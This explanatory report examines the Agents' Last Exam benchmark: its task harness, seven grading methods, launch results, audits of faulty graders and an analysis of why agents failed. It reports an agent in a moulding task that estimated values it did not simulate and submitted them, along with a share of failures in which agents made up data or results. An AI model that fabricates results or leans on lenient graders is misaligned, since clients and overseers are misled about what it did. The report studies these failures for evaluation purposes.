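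The animation tasks have the same problem. ALE's description of the field starts with a script, a storyboard and a brief about the visual style. In one sample task, the agent gets a finished character and a video of the exact movement to reproduce, and the character's skeleton must contain 19 bones with prescribed names. The task skips the step where someone decides how the character should move, though it isn't artificial, since animators sometimes work from reference footage.

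In other fields, automatic checking changes the work very little. A machine shop also wants to know whether the cutting tool will hit anything and whether the finished part has the right shape. Snorkel AI's transcript gives machining as an example of a task with many correct answers, since any tool path that meets the requirements can pass. Legal fees and tax calculations also have correct totals in ordinary practice.

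The Remote Labor Index instead kept open-ended design work and paid people to judge it, which made grading slower and left more room for disagreement. ALE's results are therefore better evidence about engineering, accounting and data analysis than about design, where an agent could get full marks without an original idea.

### What the four benchmarks leave out of a job

Clients often want changes to a first draft. An architect may redraw a kitchen several times as the client sees what is possible. GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and ALE all grade a single submission. One task in TheAgentCompany includes a revision after the manager's feedback, but the revision is worth only one point out of eight. In the newer runs of the Remote Labor Index, the agent also gets corrections from a critic, but the critic is another AI that compares the work with the original brief, so the requirements don't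 change.

Unclear requests are also rare, and in ALE this is deliberate. The submission website helps experts complete every part of the proposal, and the last review checks that the brief contains enough information. Both steps make the grading fairer, but they also do part of the agent's job in advance, because clients often pay for someone to work out what they need. When OpenAI shortened the briefs in GDPval, GPT-5's results got worse. TheAgentCompany makes agents ask for missing information, but its simulated colleagues are polite and usually know the answer.

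None of the benchmarks makes the agent responsible for its errors. Sun and colleagues describe a run in which the agent had to simulate the moulding of a plastic part and report the results. It estimated some of the values instead of taking them from the simulation, and received 48% of the credit. An engineer who did this could ruin an expensive mould, and would have to explain it to the customer. A careful engineer would also say which values were uncertain. An agent gets credit for this only if the marking scheme includes it, and on most tests a confident guess can raise its score but not lower it.

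These omissions matter less to a company that wants a first draft for an employee to check, and it can learn a good deal from all four benchmarks. A company that wants to replace the employee would be missing a large share of what it has to know.

### Would a perfect score affect GDP?

Sun and colleagues claim that if agents saturate the test, meaning they score close to the maximum, they will be able to do the underlying work well enough for industry to adopt them, and the progress may begin to show in economic output. In the talk that Snorkel AI published, Sun and Han said they wouldn't mind if agents saturated a benchmark that reflects real work, because the agents could then do that work.

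This is more plausible for ALE than for an exam. A manufacturer has good reason to be interested in an agent that can run its own simulation software from start to finish. Price would not be much of an obstacle either, since a run cost $3 to $10 on average in June 2026, less than most professionals earn in an hour.

But GDPval, which OpenAI built around GDP, is an awkward precedent. The best model's win-or-tie rate rose from 48% to 85% in the months before ALE appeared, yet Sun and colleagues themselves saw little economic effect by then. They could reply that GDPval's tasks are shorter and cover fewer fields than ALE's. Even so, high scores on one test of valuable work were not followed by the expected economic change, at least in the short term.

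ALE's design also means that its scores are only loosely connected to GDP. It doesn't weight fields by their economic importance, so an agent could gain ten percentage points from small scientific specialities without improving at the office work that employs millions. Some of the public tasks, such as the rebuilt game, produce copies that nobody would order. The law may also require a person to sign the result, however good it is.

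Sun and Han were more cautious when an audience member asked how long harder benchmarks would be needed. They compared ALE with mathematics, where researchers turned to practical reliability once models could solve olympiad problems, and they expected later versions to specialise in particular fields. A version with hundreds of tasks from one profession would provide much more information about adoption in that profession than one public task does.

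For now, ALE's low scores are more informative than a perfect score would be. If an agent fails when the brief is complete, the software is installed and the requirements don't change, it will probably fail at the same work in an ordinary office too, unless the failure is a grading error.

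## June 2026: how Agents' Last Exam runs and grades a task

An agent can fail a task in Agents' Last Exam (ALE) because of its own work, the computer it worked on or the program that graded it. In one machining task, the agent has to plan the path of a cutting tool in PowerMill, a program for preparing jobs for milling machines, so that the machine cuts the right shape from a block of material.

### Load, start and evaluate

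Sun and colleagues write each task as a program with three functions:

1. *Load* supplies the brief, the location of the files and the type of computer the task needs.
2. *Start* prepares the virtual machine, copies the input files to it and opens the software, so every agent begins from the same state.
3. *Evaluate* runs after the agent has stopped. It grades the deliverable and returns a score from 0 to 1.

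The agent works between start and evaluate. It sees the brief but not the grading code. Its machine normally has four virtual processors and 16 GB of memory, with a graphics processor for tasks such as 3D rendering. The files are in four folders:

| Folder | Contents | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| input | Files for the job, such as a blank PowerMill project | Read them |
| software | The programs for the job | Run them |
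| output | The deliverable | Write to it |
| reference | The expert's reference output | Nothing, because the folder is hidden |

Agents can also search the web, so hiding the folder is not enough. The terms in Berkeley RDI's *Request access to ALE reference (ground-truth) data* forbid users from reposting the reference outputs or showing them to an agent during a test. If a reference file is missing when grading starts, most graders return 0. This prevents a faulty set-up from accidentally producing a high score, but it can also give the agent a zero it doesn't deserve.

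The harness stops any run that reaches five hours, and the grader scores whatever is in the output folder. Only 3.8% of runs reached this limit, though the projects took experts days or weeks. Those runs averaged 20.7 points out of 100, compared with 33.2 for the rest. If they had done as well as the rest, the overall average would have been only about half a point higher.

### Fourteen desktop actions

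Codex and Claude Code work mainly through a command line, while PowerMill has menus, buttons and a 3D view. Sun and colleagues therefore gave every harness the same 14 desktop actions:

| Group | Actions |
|---|---|
| Keyboard (5) | Press a key or combination, hold a key down, release it, hold it for a set time, type text |
| Mouse (6) | Move, click, drag, press a button, release it, scroll |
| Other (3) | Take a screenshot, read the cursor's position, wait |

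To click a button, the agent takes a screenshot, works out the button's coordinates, clicks there and takes another screenshot to check the result. Models that can't process images, such as DeepSeek V4, pass this work to a second model that can.

In a talk that Snorkel AI published, Sun and Han said agents work about 50 times slower through a graphical interface than through the command line. They still expect agents to need graphical interfaces, because game companies and makers of business software often offer no other way to use their products.

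A few tasks check both the deliverable and how the agent produced it. One sound-design task, for example, requires a screenshot showing that the agent worked in an audio program.

### Seven kinds of check

A single method could not grade a metal part, a tax table and a video game, so ALE has seven:

| Kind of check | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact value | The answer must match a secret text or number | Find a password hidden in a program |
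| Table with tolerances | Each figure must be close enough to the expert's | Extract figures from a company's annual report |
| Geometry | The grader measures the distance between two surfaces | Machine a part |
| Visual | A language model compares images | Rebuild a game |
| System state | The grader replays the same inputs and compares what happens | Simulate a building's energy use |
| Text rubric | A language model answers set questions about a text | Summarise research on a company's shares |
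| Running program | The grader runs the agent's program on new data | Build a data pipeline |

Most tasks combine two or more of these. The grader usually starts with gate checks, such as whether the file opens. If the deliverable passes, the grader calculates a score, such as a weighted sum of measurements or the share of yes-or-no questions with the right answer. For a folder of files, it compares each file with the expert's version and averages the results. Some tasks also give credit for milestones, such as downloading the right file, even if later steps fail.

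Many tasks have more than one good answer. For numerical results, the expert can set an acceptable range, and any result within it gets full marks. If a task has a few distinct right answers, the grader can include a list of them.

In 88.5% of workflows, the grading code runs on a separate computer. The other 11.5% need software that is only on the virtual machine, such as PowerMill for the machining task.

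### The machining score

PowerMill first checks whether the tool would hit something or cut into the part where it shouldn't. This is a gate. If the path passes, the grader simulates the cutting and compares the result with the reference part at 10,000 points on the surface:

Score = 0.70 × (share of points within 0.3 mm) + 0.30 × (share of points within 2.0 mm)

Suppose 80% of the points are within 0.3 mm of where they should be and 95% are within 2.0 mm. The score is 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.56 + 0.285 = 0.845. The other rows below also use invented results.

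| Result | Within 0.3 mm | Within 2.0 mm | Collision | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect part | 100% | 100% | No | 1.000 |
| Good part with some errors | 80% | 95% | No | 0.845 |
| Rough shape only | 0% | 100% | No | 0.300 |
| Good part, but the tool hits a clamp | 80% | 95% | Yes | 0 |

Only the perfect part counts towards the pass rate. A workshop would probably scrap even the part that scored 0.845, because 5% of its surface is more than 2 mm out of place. For this task, the mean score is a poor measure of how many parts a customer could use.

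Scoring a collision as zero is harsh but realistic, because a collision can break the tool or damage the machine. The formula also treats every point on the surface alike, which is less realistic. On a real part, a bearing hole may have to be accurate to a few hundredths of a millimetre, while accuracy matters little on the underside.

### A plastic mould and an orchestral score

Sun and colleagues describe several runs by Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, including the moulding simulation in which the agent estimated some values. The agent got a prepared Moldex3D project for a four-cavity mould, a file of process settings and a template for the results. It had to enter the settings, simulate filling, packing, cooling and warping, and report figures such as the injection pressure, the clamping force and the part's weight.

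The gates reject a results file that is missing, is unreadable or has no values. After that, each figure must be within 1% of the expert's simulation. The agent worked through the set-up, submitted the file with its estimates and scored 0.476. That score would fit 10 correct figures out of 21, though Sun and colleagues don't say how many figures there were.

Partial credit seems fair in one respect, since the agent did part of the job. But the grading doesn't distinguish estimates from measurements, so a lucky guess within 1% would have counted as correct.

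In another run, the agent had to turn a recording of a piece for 27 instruments into sheet music with the notation program Dorico. It had to submit three files: a printable score, a MIDI file (which stores the notes in digital form) and a screenshot of the program. If any file is missing, the agent gets 0. Otherwise, 30% of the grade is for pitch, 30% for rhythm, 20% for dynamics, 10% for assigning the right instruments and 10% for layout.

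The agent exported the MIDI file, but Sun and colleagues could not confirm the printable score or the screenshot. The agent got 0, and the grader never compared its notes with the reference, although the notes carry most of the marks. A missing printable score is a serious failure because an orchestra can't play from a MIDI file, but a missing screenshot, which no client would mind, would also have led to a 0.

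### The tasks that do use an LLM judge

Snorkel AI describes ALE's graders as deterministic, meaning the same file always gets the same score, and says ALE does not use an LLM as a judge. Its page for version 1.1 repeats this. Sun and colleagues also list deterministic scripts as ALE's only grading method when they compare it with other benchmarks.

Their own count of the first version's published code contradicts this. Code alone grades 93.2% of the workflows, and an LLM judge helps grade the other 6.8%, which fits 10 of 148 workflows. This share is much smaller than in TheAgentCompany, where an LLM judge helps grade 51 of 175 tasks. The share may be different for the private workflows.

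The judge assesses work such as rendered scenes, music production and animation. Sun and colleagues give it only yes-or-no questions, and code turns the answers into a score. For the rebuilt game, for instance, the judge compares screenshots of both versions and answers whether the maps have the same layout.

In an animation task, the grader combines such questions with a comparison of the agent's video and the reference. Opus 4.7 scored 0.43 on this task. Its video lasted about 4 seconds instead of 13.6, and the character moved too little because the agent had reduced the motion to avoid distorting the body.

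Sun and colleagues give three reasons for using LLM judges so rarely. Updating the judge could change the rankings even if the agents stay the same. Asking a judge a general question about whether work looks right doesn't separate correct work from nearly correct work. And anyone with the files can rerun a script without paying for a model.

"Agents' Last Exam" also says that its judges never assess a deliverable as a whole, but some of the questions it prints come close to requiring that. One is "Is the whole object coherent and complete enough to pass?" The answer depends on what the judge considers good enough, which is the problem that narrow questions are supposed to solve.

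### Scripts compared with human graders

Once a script exists, grading another agent costs almost nothing. Snorkel AI's archived leaderboard lists 45 combinations of model and harness. Grading that many would be very expensive with GDPval's human graders, who spend more than an hour on each comparison. The expense comes earlier, when engineers write a grader for each workflow. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) examined the graders of 82 public tasks, which have about 43,000 lines of code, or more than 500 per task.

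Scripts also grade more consistently than LLM judges or humans. In *Who Grades the Graders?*, Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave an LLM judge at Scale AI three identical copies of a deliverable. The judge scored them 0, 0.125 and 0.175, while a script gave all three the same score. Human graders also vary, as they did in GDPval.

Other researchers can check ALE's scores to some extent. According to Berkeley RDI's *Request access to the ALE task data archive*, approved users can get the inputs, software and reference outputs in one download and run tasks on their own computers. The agents are less consistent than the scripts. When Sun and colleagues repeated runs, the main agents' mean scores typically had a standard deviation of one to three points.

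People grade better than automated checks when an agent finds a good solution that nobody expected. Shi and colleagues describe a task in OSWorld 2.0, a newer version of the desktop test, in which the agent has to arrange a meeting. An agent that succeeds by a slightly different route than expected gets zero, the same as one that did nothing, even though a person would see that the meeting was in the calendar.

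Scripts can also miss obvious mistakes, because they check only what they were written to check. Shi and colleagues took 38 office tasks and changed the most important number in each correct deliverable. In 25 cases the script still gave full marks. In the other 13 it detected the error but lowered the score by only 0.4% to 10.7%.

AI models wrote these graders for Scale AI's training tasks, not for ALE. Scale AI, which co-runs the Remote Labor Index, also has a commercial interest in better grading. But the experiment shows why the choice of measure matters. Under a pass rate like ALE's, any deduction prevents a pass, so the 13 deliverables would have failed and the 25 would have passed. A mean score would have made all 38 look nearly perfect. Human graders could have missed some of the wrong numbers too.

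Shi and colleagues recommend gates for the facts a document must get right, with partial credit for the rest. ALE already has this structure, but its gates catch only the errors they check for, and many check only that a file exists and has the right format.

### When the reference is wrong

If the expert's reference output contains a mistake, the script that compares agents' work with it will take marks off every agent that gets the correct result. A human grader who knows the field might notice the mistake. ALE's reviewers check each reference output before they accept a task, but nobody looks at every failed run afterwards.

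*FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of physics research, reports such a check. The physicists who contributed its tasks read the records of three runs by GPT-6 Astra and explained each failure, and a second group reviewed their explanations. They found that some correct results had been marked as failures, so the published pass rate was too low. The paper cites similar work on other leading benchmarks, where experts traced many failures to grading errors, wrong reference solutions and unclear questions.

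Sun and colleagues analysed failed runs, but they used language models to do so, and their categories cover only failures caused by the agent or its working environment, not grading errors. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) has a better design. It separates real failures from grading errors, broken tasks and cases with too little evidence to decide, and only then examines what the agent did wrong. But its sample contains only runs graded as failures, so it can't find bad work that a grader passed.

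### An audit of ALE's graders

Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at ByteDance, looked for errors in both directions. ALE's list of contributors also includes a Daoan Zhang, the same name as the lead author. They chose 82 public tasks that can run without a screen and had a language model read the grading code and report suspected defects. A second model then tried to refute each report. Where they could, the researchers built a deliverable that would expose the defect and ran it through the real grader.

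| Stage | Suspected defects |
|---|---|
| Reported by the first model | 723 |
| Left after the second model's objections | 158 |
| Tested with a real deliverable | 70 |
| Confirmed | 36 |
| Refuted | 2 |
| Inconclusive or failed to run | 32 |

The confirmed defects affect 27 of the 82 tasks, about a third. The grader demonstrably scored at least one deliverable wrongly in each of them. If all the untested suspicions were also correct, the number would be 62, but that figure is much less reliable.

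Of the 158 suspected defects, 91 made a grader too lenient and 29 made it too strict. In another 19, the grader omitted something that the task required. The rest involved crashes or inconsistent results. Some lenient graders compare totals without checking the records behind them, and others inspect the text of a program without running it. One overly strict grader gives no marks for a standard notation.

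In 31 of the 70 tests, the expert's reference output didn't get full marks, so those tests were inconclusive. The references or graders may be faulty, or the auditors' computers may have differed from ALE's. Anyone who runs ALE outside Berkeley should therefore grade the reference outputs first, because an agent's failure means very little on a computer where the expert's work can't pass either.

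A lenient grader changes a score only when an agent submits the kind of faulty work it wrongly accepts, so a defect in a third of the tasks doesn't mean that a third of the scores are wrong. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how often this happened. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) points out that lenient grading inflates the scores of deficient systems, while strict grading withholds credit for correct work. ALE's lenient graders could therefore make weak agents look closer to strong ones than they are. The audit leaves out the tasks that need a screen, which include much of the design and engineering work.

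Other benchmarks have had grading problems like ALE's. The same researchers found that the graders for 36 of 106 tasks in DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, gave full marks to incomplete solutions. In 2024, 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench and flagged 61% for tests that could reject valid solutions. On MCP-Atlas, a test of how agents use tools, an LLM judge that graded the same answers twice gave different verdicts on 72 of 500 tasks.

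Builders can find many of these defects with little effort before they release a benchmark. Shi and colleagues advise them to damage a correct deliverable on purpose and check whether the score falls. For the machining task, that could mean moving one hole by 5 mm. The hole may contain so few of the 10,000 points that the score barely changes, even though a workshop would have to throw the part away.

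## June 2026: the first results of Agents' Last Exam and what they show about difficulty

Sun and colleagues ran 30 combinations of model and harness on the public tasks of Agents' Last Exam (ALE). The best combination, Codex with GPT-5.5, got full credit on 24.0% of the tasks. Claude Code with Claude Fable 5, the newest model in the comparison, got full credit on 22.0%.

### The launch table

The 152 public tasks fall into three difficulty tiers: Near-Term (67 tasks), Full-Spectrum (55) and Last-Exam (38). These counts add up to 160 because some tasks belong to two tiers. Each tier column below gives the pass rate followed by the mean score, both in percent.

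| Model | Harness | Near-Term | Full-Spectrum | Last-Exam | Overall pass rate | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 38.1 / 64.7 | 22.7 / 36.0 | 0.0 / 11.2 | 24.0% | $570 |
| GPT-5.5 | ALE-Claw | 32.8 / 67.4 | 23.6 / 41.1 | 2.6 / 12.8 | 23.0% | $326 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Code | 34.3 / 63.4 | 20.9 / 34.1 | 0.0 / 5.2 | 22.0% | $2,402 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenClaw | 35.8 / 65.7 | 18.2 / 32.1 | 0.0 / 10.9 | 21.1% | $477 |
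| GPT-5.5 | Cursor | 32.1 / 60.8 | 20.0 / 32.7 | 2.6 / 10.7 | 20.7% | $180 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenClaw | 33.6 / 57.8 | 19.4 / 34.3 | 0.0 / 7.3 | 20.5% | $310 |
| Composer 2.5 | Cursor | 34.3 / 61.1 | 18.2 / 30.8 | 0.0 / 8.8 | 20.4% | $87 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Cursor | 29.9 / 61.2 | 20.0 / 37.6 | 2.6 / 11.4 | 20.4% | $2,012 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 26.9 / 60.2 | 10.9 / 27.5 | 0.0 / 5.2 | 15.8% | $1,894 |
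| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 20.9 / 54.3 | 12.7 / 29.1 | 0.0 / 10.0 | 13.2% | $1,928 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | OpenClaw | 19.9 / 43.8 | 10.9 / 23.8 | 0.0 / 2.5 | 12.4% | $335 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 13.4 / 22.8 | 3.6 / 7.7 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 7.2% | $144 |
| Grok 4.3 | OpenClaw | 6.7 / 24.4 | 3.6 / 12.9 | 0.0 / 2.3 | 4.3% | $91 |

OpenClaw is an open-source harness, and ALE-Claw is the Berkeley team's simplified version, which leaves out features that a single task doesn't need, such as long-term memory. Composer 2.5 is Cursor's own model. The cost is what the model's provider charges for one run through all three tiers.

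The order of the top agents is uncertain. With 152 tasks, the margin of error on a pass rate of 24% is about 7 percentage points either way, and Codex with GPT-5.5 is only about three tasks ahead of Claude Code with Fable 5. Which agent comes first also depends on the measure. ALE-Claw with GPT-5.5 has a higher mean score than Codex in every tier, but Codex got a full score on slightly more tasks.

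Most of the leading agents earned around 60% of the available credit on the Near-Term tasks but passed only about a third of them. They usually got much of a task right but also got something wrong. Neither figure measures how much a client would mind the mistakes.

Higher scores soon followed. Berkeley RDI reported 30.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July, and Claude Opus 5.5 leads Snorkel AI's archived leaderboard with 38.2%.

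### 24.0% or 26.2%?

Press reports often give 26.2% for the best agent and an average of 2.6% for the hardest tier. Both numbers differ from the current table because Sun and colleagues have revised their paper several times, changing the tasks and the results.

The figure of 26.2% matches 39 passes out of 149 tasks, the total in an early version's charts of individual tasks (59 Near-Term, 55 Full-Spectrum and 35 Last-Exam). Another version of the appendix gives 25.3% as the top result for GPT-5.5, which matches 38 out of 150. The current 24.0% matches 36.5 out of 152. Half a task is possible because the team ran some agents more than once and averaged the results.

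The added tasks explain only a small part of the drop, since 39 passes out of 152 would still be 25.7%. The rest comes from fewer passes, perhaps because the first result was slightly lucky and averaging over repeated runs corrected for that, or because the team fixed some tasks and graders. The drop is well within the margin of error, so it isn't evidence that the agent got worse.

The more important change is in the hardest tier, where an abstract from the launch gives an average pass rate of 2.6% for the mainstream combinations of model and harness. In the current table, 2.6% is the best result of any agent in this tier. The average for the 16 mainstream combinations is about 0.7%, because four passed one task each and the other 12 passed none. Snorkel AI was already reporting an average below 1% at the end of June.

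Other figures changed too, including the highest overall mean score, achieved by ALE-Claw with GPT-5.5, which went from 48.0% to 45.8%. A newer model's score is therefore comparable with the launch results only if both come from the same version of the tasks.

### What the tiers mean

Testing an agent on the whole public set is expensive, so Sun and colleagues created the tiers partly to let other groups choose a subset that fits their budget:

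- Near-Term has tasks that leading agents can already partly complete. It is meant for frequent testing.
- Full-Spectrum has at least one task from each of the 55 subdomains, whether easy or hard.
- Last-Exam has the hardest tasks, on which most agents have a pass rate of 0%. Sun and colleagues recommend it for occasional milestones.

Only Full-Spectrum is defined independently of how well agents do. Near-Term consists roughly of the tasks where the agents of early 2026 made some progress, and Last-Exam of those where they made very little. A score near zero on Last-Exam is therefore partly a result of how the tasks were chosen, and testing the same agents on them again reveals little new.

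The selection also lowers the overall pass rate. Codex with GPT-5.5 passed none of the 38 Last-Exam tasks and 32% of the other 114. Its overall pass rate would have been higher on a public set with fewer of the hardest tasks, as Claude Opus 4.7's was on the full pool.

Some Last-Exam tasks clearly need rare expertise, such as calculating how silicon absorbs light or planning the path of a spacecraft with a weak engine. The tier also includes tasks that would look more ordinary to the people who do them, such as extracting figures from companies' annual reports, checking the documents of a merger for contradictions, laying out a circuit board and scoring the difficulty of an aerobics routine. On average, agents did worst at turning flat drawings into a 3D model of a building.

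A task can also be in this tier because full credit is very hard to get. The moulding simulation, with its 1% tolerance, is a Last-Exam task, and the machining task, which requires a perfect part, appears to be one too. Tasks with a broken grader or a wrong reference output would also end up in this tier, because no agent can pass them. The ByteDance audit found defects of this kind in ALE's graders but did not report them by tier.

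There are only 38 tasks, so an agent that moves from 0% to 2.6% has solved one task. Zero passes is also weak evidence that an agent can do none of this work, because an agent that could do 7% of it would still have about a 6% chance of failing all 38 tasks.

The mean score, which ranges from 0.0% to 12.8%, is more useful here because it separates agents with the same pass rate. Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Fable 5 both passed no tasks, but GPT-5.5 received about twice as much partial credit.

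### The missing human score

Sun and colleagues do not report how many of the tasks a person would pass. Each task has an expert's reference output, which should get full marks because the grader compares other outputs with it. The reference shows that at least one person could produce the deliverable, but not how often a second expert given the same brief would pass the same grader.

Competent professionals would probably not pass some tasks often. Two skilled musicians who transcribe a recording of 27 instruments will almost certainly hear a few notes differently, and one wrong note is enough to miss full credit. Most competent professionals should pass tasks with a single correct total, such as legal fees. The five-hour limit would also keep many people from passing, since the original projects took days or weeks.

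GDPval and the Remote Labor Index avoid this problem by using human work as the standard. A 24% pass rate on ALE could be far below the human level or, in the strictest fields, closer to it than it looks. To find out, the team would have to pay a second expert in each field to attempt the tasks. This would be expensive, but having experts attempt even 30 or 40 tasks would help a lot.

### 82% on one command-line test and 23% on another

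ALE has no human score, so the best evidence that it is difficult comes from comparing it with other benchmarks. Codex with GPT-5.5 had scored 82% on Terminal-Bench but passed only 23.3% of ALE-CLI, a subset of 105 ALE tasks that run on Linux and that an agent can attempt without seeing a screen.

| Codex with GPT-5.5 | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 82% |
| ALE-CLI, all 105 tasks | 23.3% |
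| ALE-CLI, Near-Term (47 tasks) | 37.2% |
| ALE-CLI, Full-Spectrum (42 tasks) | 19.0% |
| ALE-CLI, Last-Exam (20 tasks) | 0.0% |

The built-in failures on the 20 Last-Exam tasks account for little of this gap. Without those tasks, the pass rate on ALE-CLI would be about 29%, still more than 50 points below the rate on Terminal-Bench.

Sun and colleagues conclude that ALE's tasks are substantially harder and need longer sessions. That is probably the main reason the pass rates differ, but the two tests also cover different subjects. Terminal-Bench consists of work that software developers do in a terminal, and AI companies have trained their models heavily on such work. ALE-CLI consists of tasks from biology, finance or engineering that can be done on a command line. An agent may use its tools equally well on both tests and still be unable to recognize a good deliverable in these fields. ALE's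 grading could also be stricter, and comparing the two pass rates can't separate these causes.

Graphical software may make individual tasks harder, but it can't be the chief reason for the low scores, because GPT-5.5 did no better on tasks that don't need it. It scored 23.3% on ALE-CLI, the subset made up of those tasks, and 24.0% overall, which implies about 26% on the remaining 47 tasks.

### Few clicks in graphical programs

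About a third of the public tasks are meant mainly for graphical programs, but clicks, keystrokes and screenshots made up only a small share of the actions in most of the combinations that Sun and colleagues tested. The agents wrote scripts instead, even when the expert would have used the program's menus.

Sun and colleagues connect this habit to missing expertise. They say an agent that doesn't know the professional software improvises a script instead. That is plausible for some tasks, but in others the script may be the better choice, because agents are slow in graphical interfaces. A human expert with the same programming skill might avoid the menus too. The share of actions also understates how many tasks involve the screen, because one script can replace a hundred clicks.

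A script does harm when it works differently from the program it replaces. In moulding, for example, an agent can't expect a few lines of its own code to calculate pressures correctly in place of Moldex3D's simulation.

### Stronger and weaker fields

Sun and colleagues averaged the scores of Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 over several harnesses for each group of fields. The two models had similar strengths. They did best in computational mathematics and in agriculture and the environment, with mean scores of roughly 55% to 85%. They scored lower in business and law, at 50% to 55%, and lowest in education, at less than 25%.

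Each group has only about 12 public tasks on average, and Sun and colleagues left out transport because it had too few.

Agents' Last Exam suggests two reasons why scores differ between fields: models are more capable in some fields than in others, and training gives them more practice with tools in fields close to programming. The high score for agriculture and the environment fits the second explanation only if its tasks are mostly data analysis. The tasks may also differ in difficulty between fields. Nobody tried to make the education tasks as hard as the mathematics tasks, and a group with several Last-Exam tasks will have a low average even if the models know the field well. The ranking is therefore a poor guide to which profession AI will affect first.

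### Why the agents failed

Sun and colleagues examined why runs failed for one combination, Claude Code with Opus 4.7. OpenAI's Codex read the records of each failed run and wrote a short report on what the agent did well and badly, citing a file for every claim. To save money, the researchers let Codex read a log of the agent's actions but not the full transcript. GPT-4o, a much older model, then assigned each report to a category.

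| Group | Cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Approach (47%) | Wrong strategy | 30% |
| | Stopped early or left out a deliverable | 17% |
| Understanding (31%) | Lacked knowledge of the field | 25% |
| | Made up data or results | 6% |
| Execution (22%) | Wrong format or location | 10% |
| | Programming or calculation error | 8% |
| | Trouble with a graphical program or browser | 4% |

In its main text, Agents' Last Exam combines the first two groups, which make up roughly three quarters of the failures, and concludes that domain knowledge is the main bottleneck. The appendix does not support this conclusion, because its instructions define a wrong strategy as a mistake that ignorance of the field does *not* explain, such as ignoring a condition in the brief. Only 25% of the failures are in the category for missing knowledge, fewer than in the one for wrong strategy.

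Even the 25% may be too high, because GPT-4o had to count a mistake as a gap in knowledge if a domain expert would have avoided it. Experts would avoid most of the mistakes in the table, including many that don't take expertise to avoid.

The chest X-ray task shows how hard it is to distinguish missing knowledge from other causes of failure. The agent examined a few images in detail, then decided the remaining cases from the coordinates of the markings and some rules of thumb. It submitted all three files in the correct format and scored 0.333. A radiologist would have looked at every image, which suggests that the agent lacked expert knowledge. But the agent had already shown that it knew how to examine an X-ray before it stopped doing so.

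In a video task, the agent had to cut a bird out of green-screen footage, place it in front of a sky and match a reference picture. It used the editing program DaVinci Resolve and exported a video, but it mistook a plausible clip of a bird against a sky for the target, never made the required edit and scored 0. Sun and colleagues attribute the failure to the agent misreading the pictures rather than to trouble with the software.

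Agents that fail because they lack knowledge probably need better training, or at least better reference material. An agent that checked its work against the brief before submitting might catch many of the missing deliverables and wrong formats, which together make up 27% of the failures. The critic that the Center for AI Safety added to the Remote Labor Index does this kind of checking.

These shares all come from one fairly weak combination of model and harness. Opus 4.7 passed about 11 more tasks in Cursor than in Claude Code, so it probably didn't fail those tasks in Claude Code for lack of knowledge. Sun and colleagues also don't report having people check the categories, so differences of a few points between causes mean little.

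### Does the model matter three times as much as the harness?

Sun and colleagues claim that the choice of model matters about three times as much as the choice of harness. In the OpenClaw harness, the best model, GPT-5.5, had a pass rate 16.8 points higher than the worst, Grok 4.3. When they kept the model fixed and changed the harness, the pass rate varied by 4.9 points for GPT-5.5 and by 7.2 points for Opus 4.7.

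The comparison is biased towards showing that the model matters more than the harness. It includes 14 models but only five harnesses for GPT-5.5 and three for Opus 4.7, and a range tends to grow as more items are added. The models also differ more in quality than the harnesses do. They include cheap ones such as MiniMax M2.7, which cost $29 to run on the whole set and passed 5.9% of tasks, while the harnesses are mostly well-developed commercial products. Among GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro alone, the pass rate in OpenClaw varies by 7.0 points, about as much as Opus 4.7's pass rate varies between harnesses.

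GPT-5.4 is the clearest exception to the claim, and the harness comparison leaves it out:

| Harness | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 7.2% | 24.0% | – |
| ALE-Claw | 11.8% | 23.0% | 18.4% |
| OpenClaw | 20.5% | 21.1% | 15.1% |
| Cursor | – | 20.7% | 20.4% |
| Claude Code | – | – | 13.2% |

GPT-5.4 passed almost three times as many tasks in OpenClaw as in Codex, a difference of 13.3 points. Moving from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 raised the pass rate by 0.6 points in OpenClaw and by 16.8 points in Codex, where the gain was as large as the gap between the best and worst of 14 models. No single ratio can describe these results, because the effect of a better model depends on the harness and vice versa.

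GPT-5.4's low score in Codex may have a technical cause. The model earned no partial credit on the 38 Last-Exam tasks there, although even Grok 4.3 earned a little, and it is strange for a model to do so badly in its own company's harness. But GPT-5.4's score in ALE-Claw, where nothing looks broken, is still 8.7 points below its score in OpenClaw. This gap weakens the team's statement that ALE-Claw performs about as well as OpenClaw with the same model, though it holds for GPT-5.5.

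On ALE-CLI, Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 16.7% of tasks in Claude Code, 13.3% in ForgeCode, 13.2% in Hermes, 11.9% in Terminus and 9.0% in OpenHands, the harness used in TheAgentCompany's first experiments. The range is only 7.7 percentage points, but the same model passed almost twice as many tasks in Claude Code as in OpenHands.

A weak model performs poorly in any of these harnesses, so it is reasonable to think that the model generally matters more than the harness. Among the best few models, however, the choice of harness can matter just as much as the choice of model, so a result such as "GPT-5.4 scores 20.5% on ALE" is incomplete unless it names the harness.

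### The five-hour limit

Overall, 3.8% of runs reached the five-hour limit, ranging from about 1% for the simplest harnesses to 5.7% for OpenClaw. In a breakdown with an overall rate of 2.9%, Last-Exam tasks had the highest rate, 4.4%, compared with 2.4% for Near-Term tasks.

Runs on Agents' Last Exam that hit the time limit scored an average of 2.0 out of 100, so few of them would probably have succeeded with more time. Codex was an exception, averaging 41.3 on runs that hit the limit and 32.5 on the others, perhaps because it kept working on tasks where it was making progress.

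Most agents stopped long before they had to. ALE-Claw with GPT-5.5 took about 20 minutes per task and Codex with the same model about two and a half hours. Given how long the original projects took, an agent that stops after 20 minutes has often misjudged the job. The 17% of failures in which Opus 4.7 stopped early or left out a deliverable are consistent with this.

### Higher costs, similar scores

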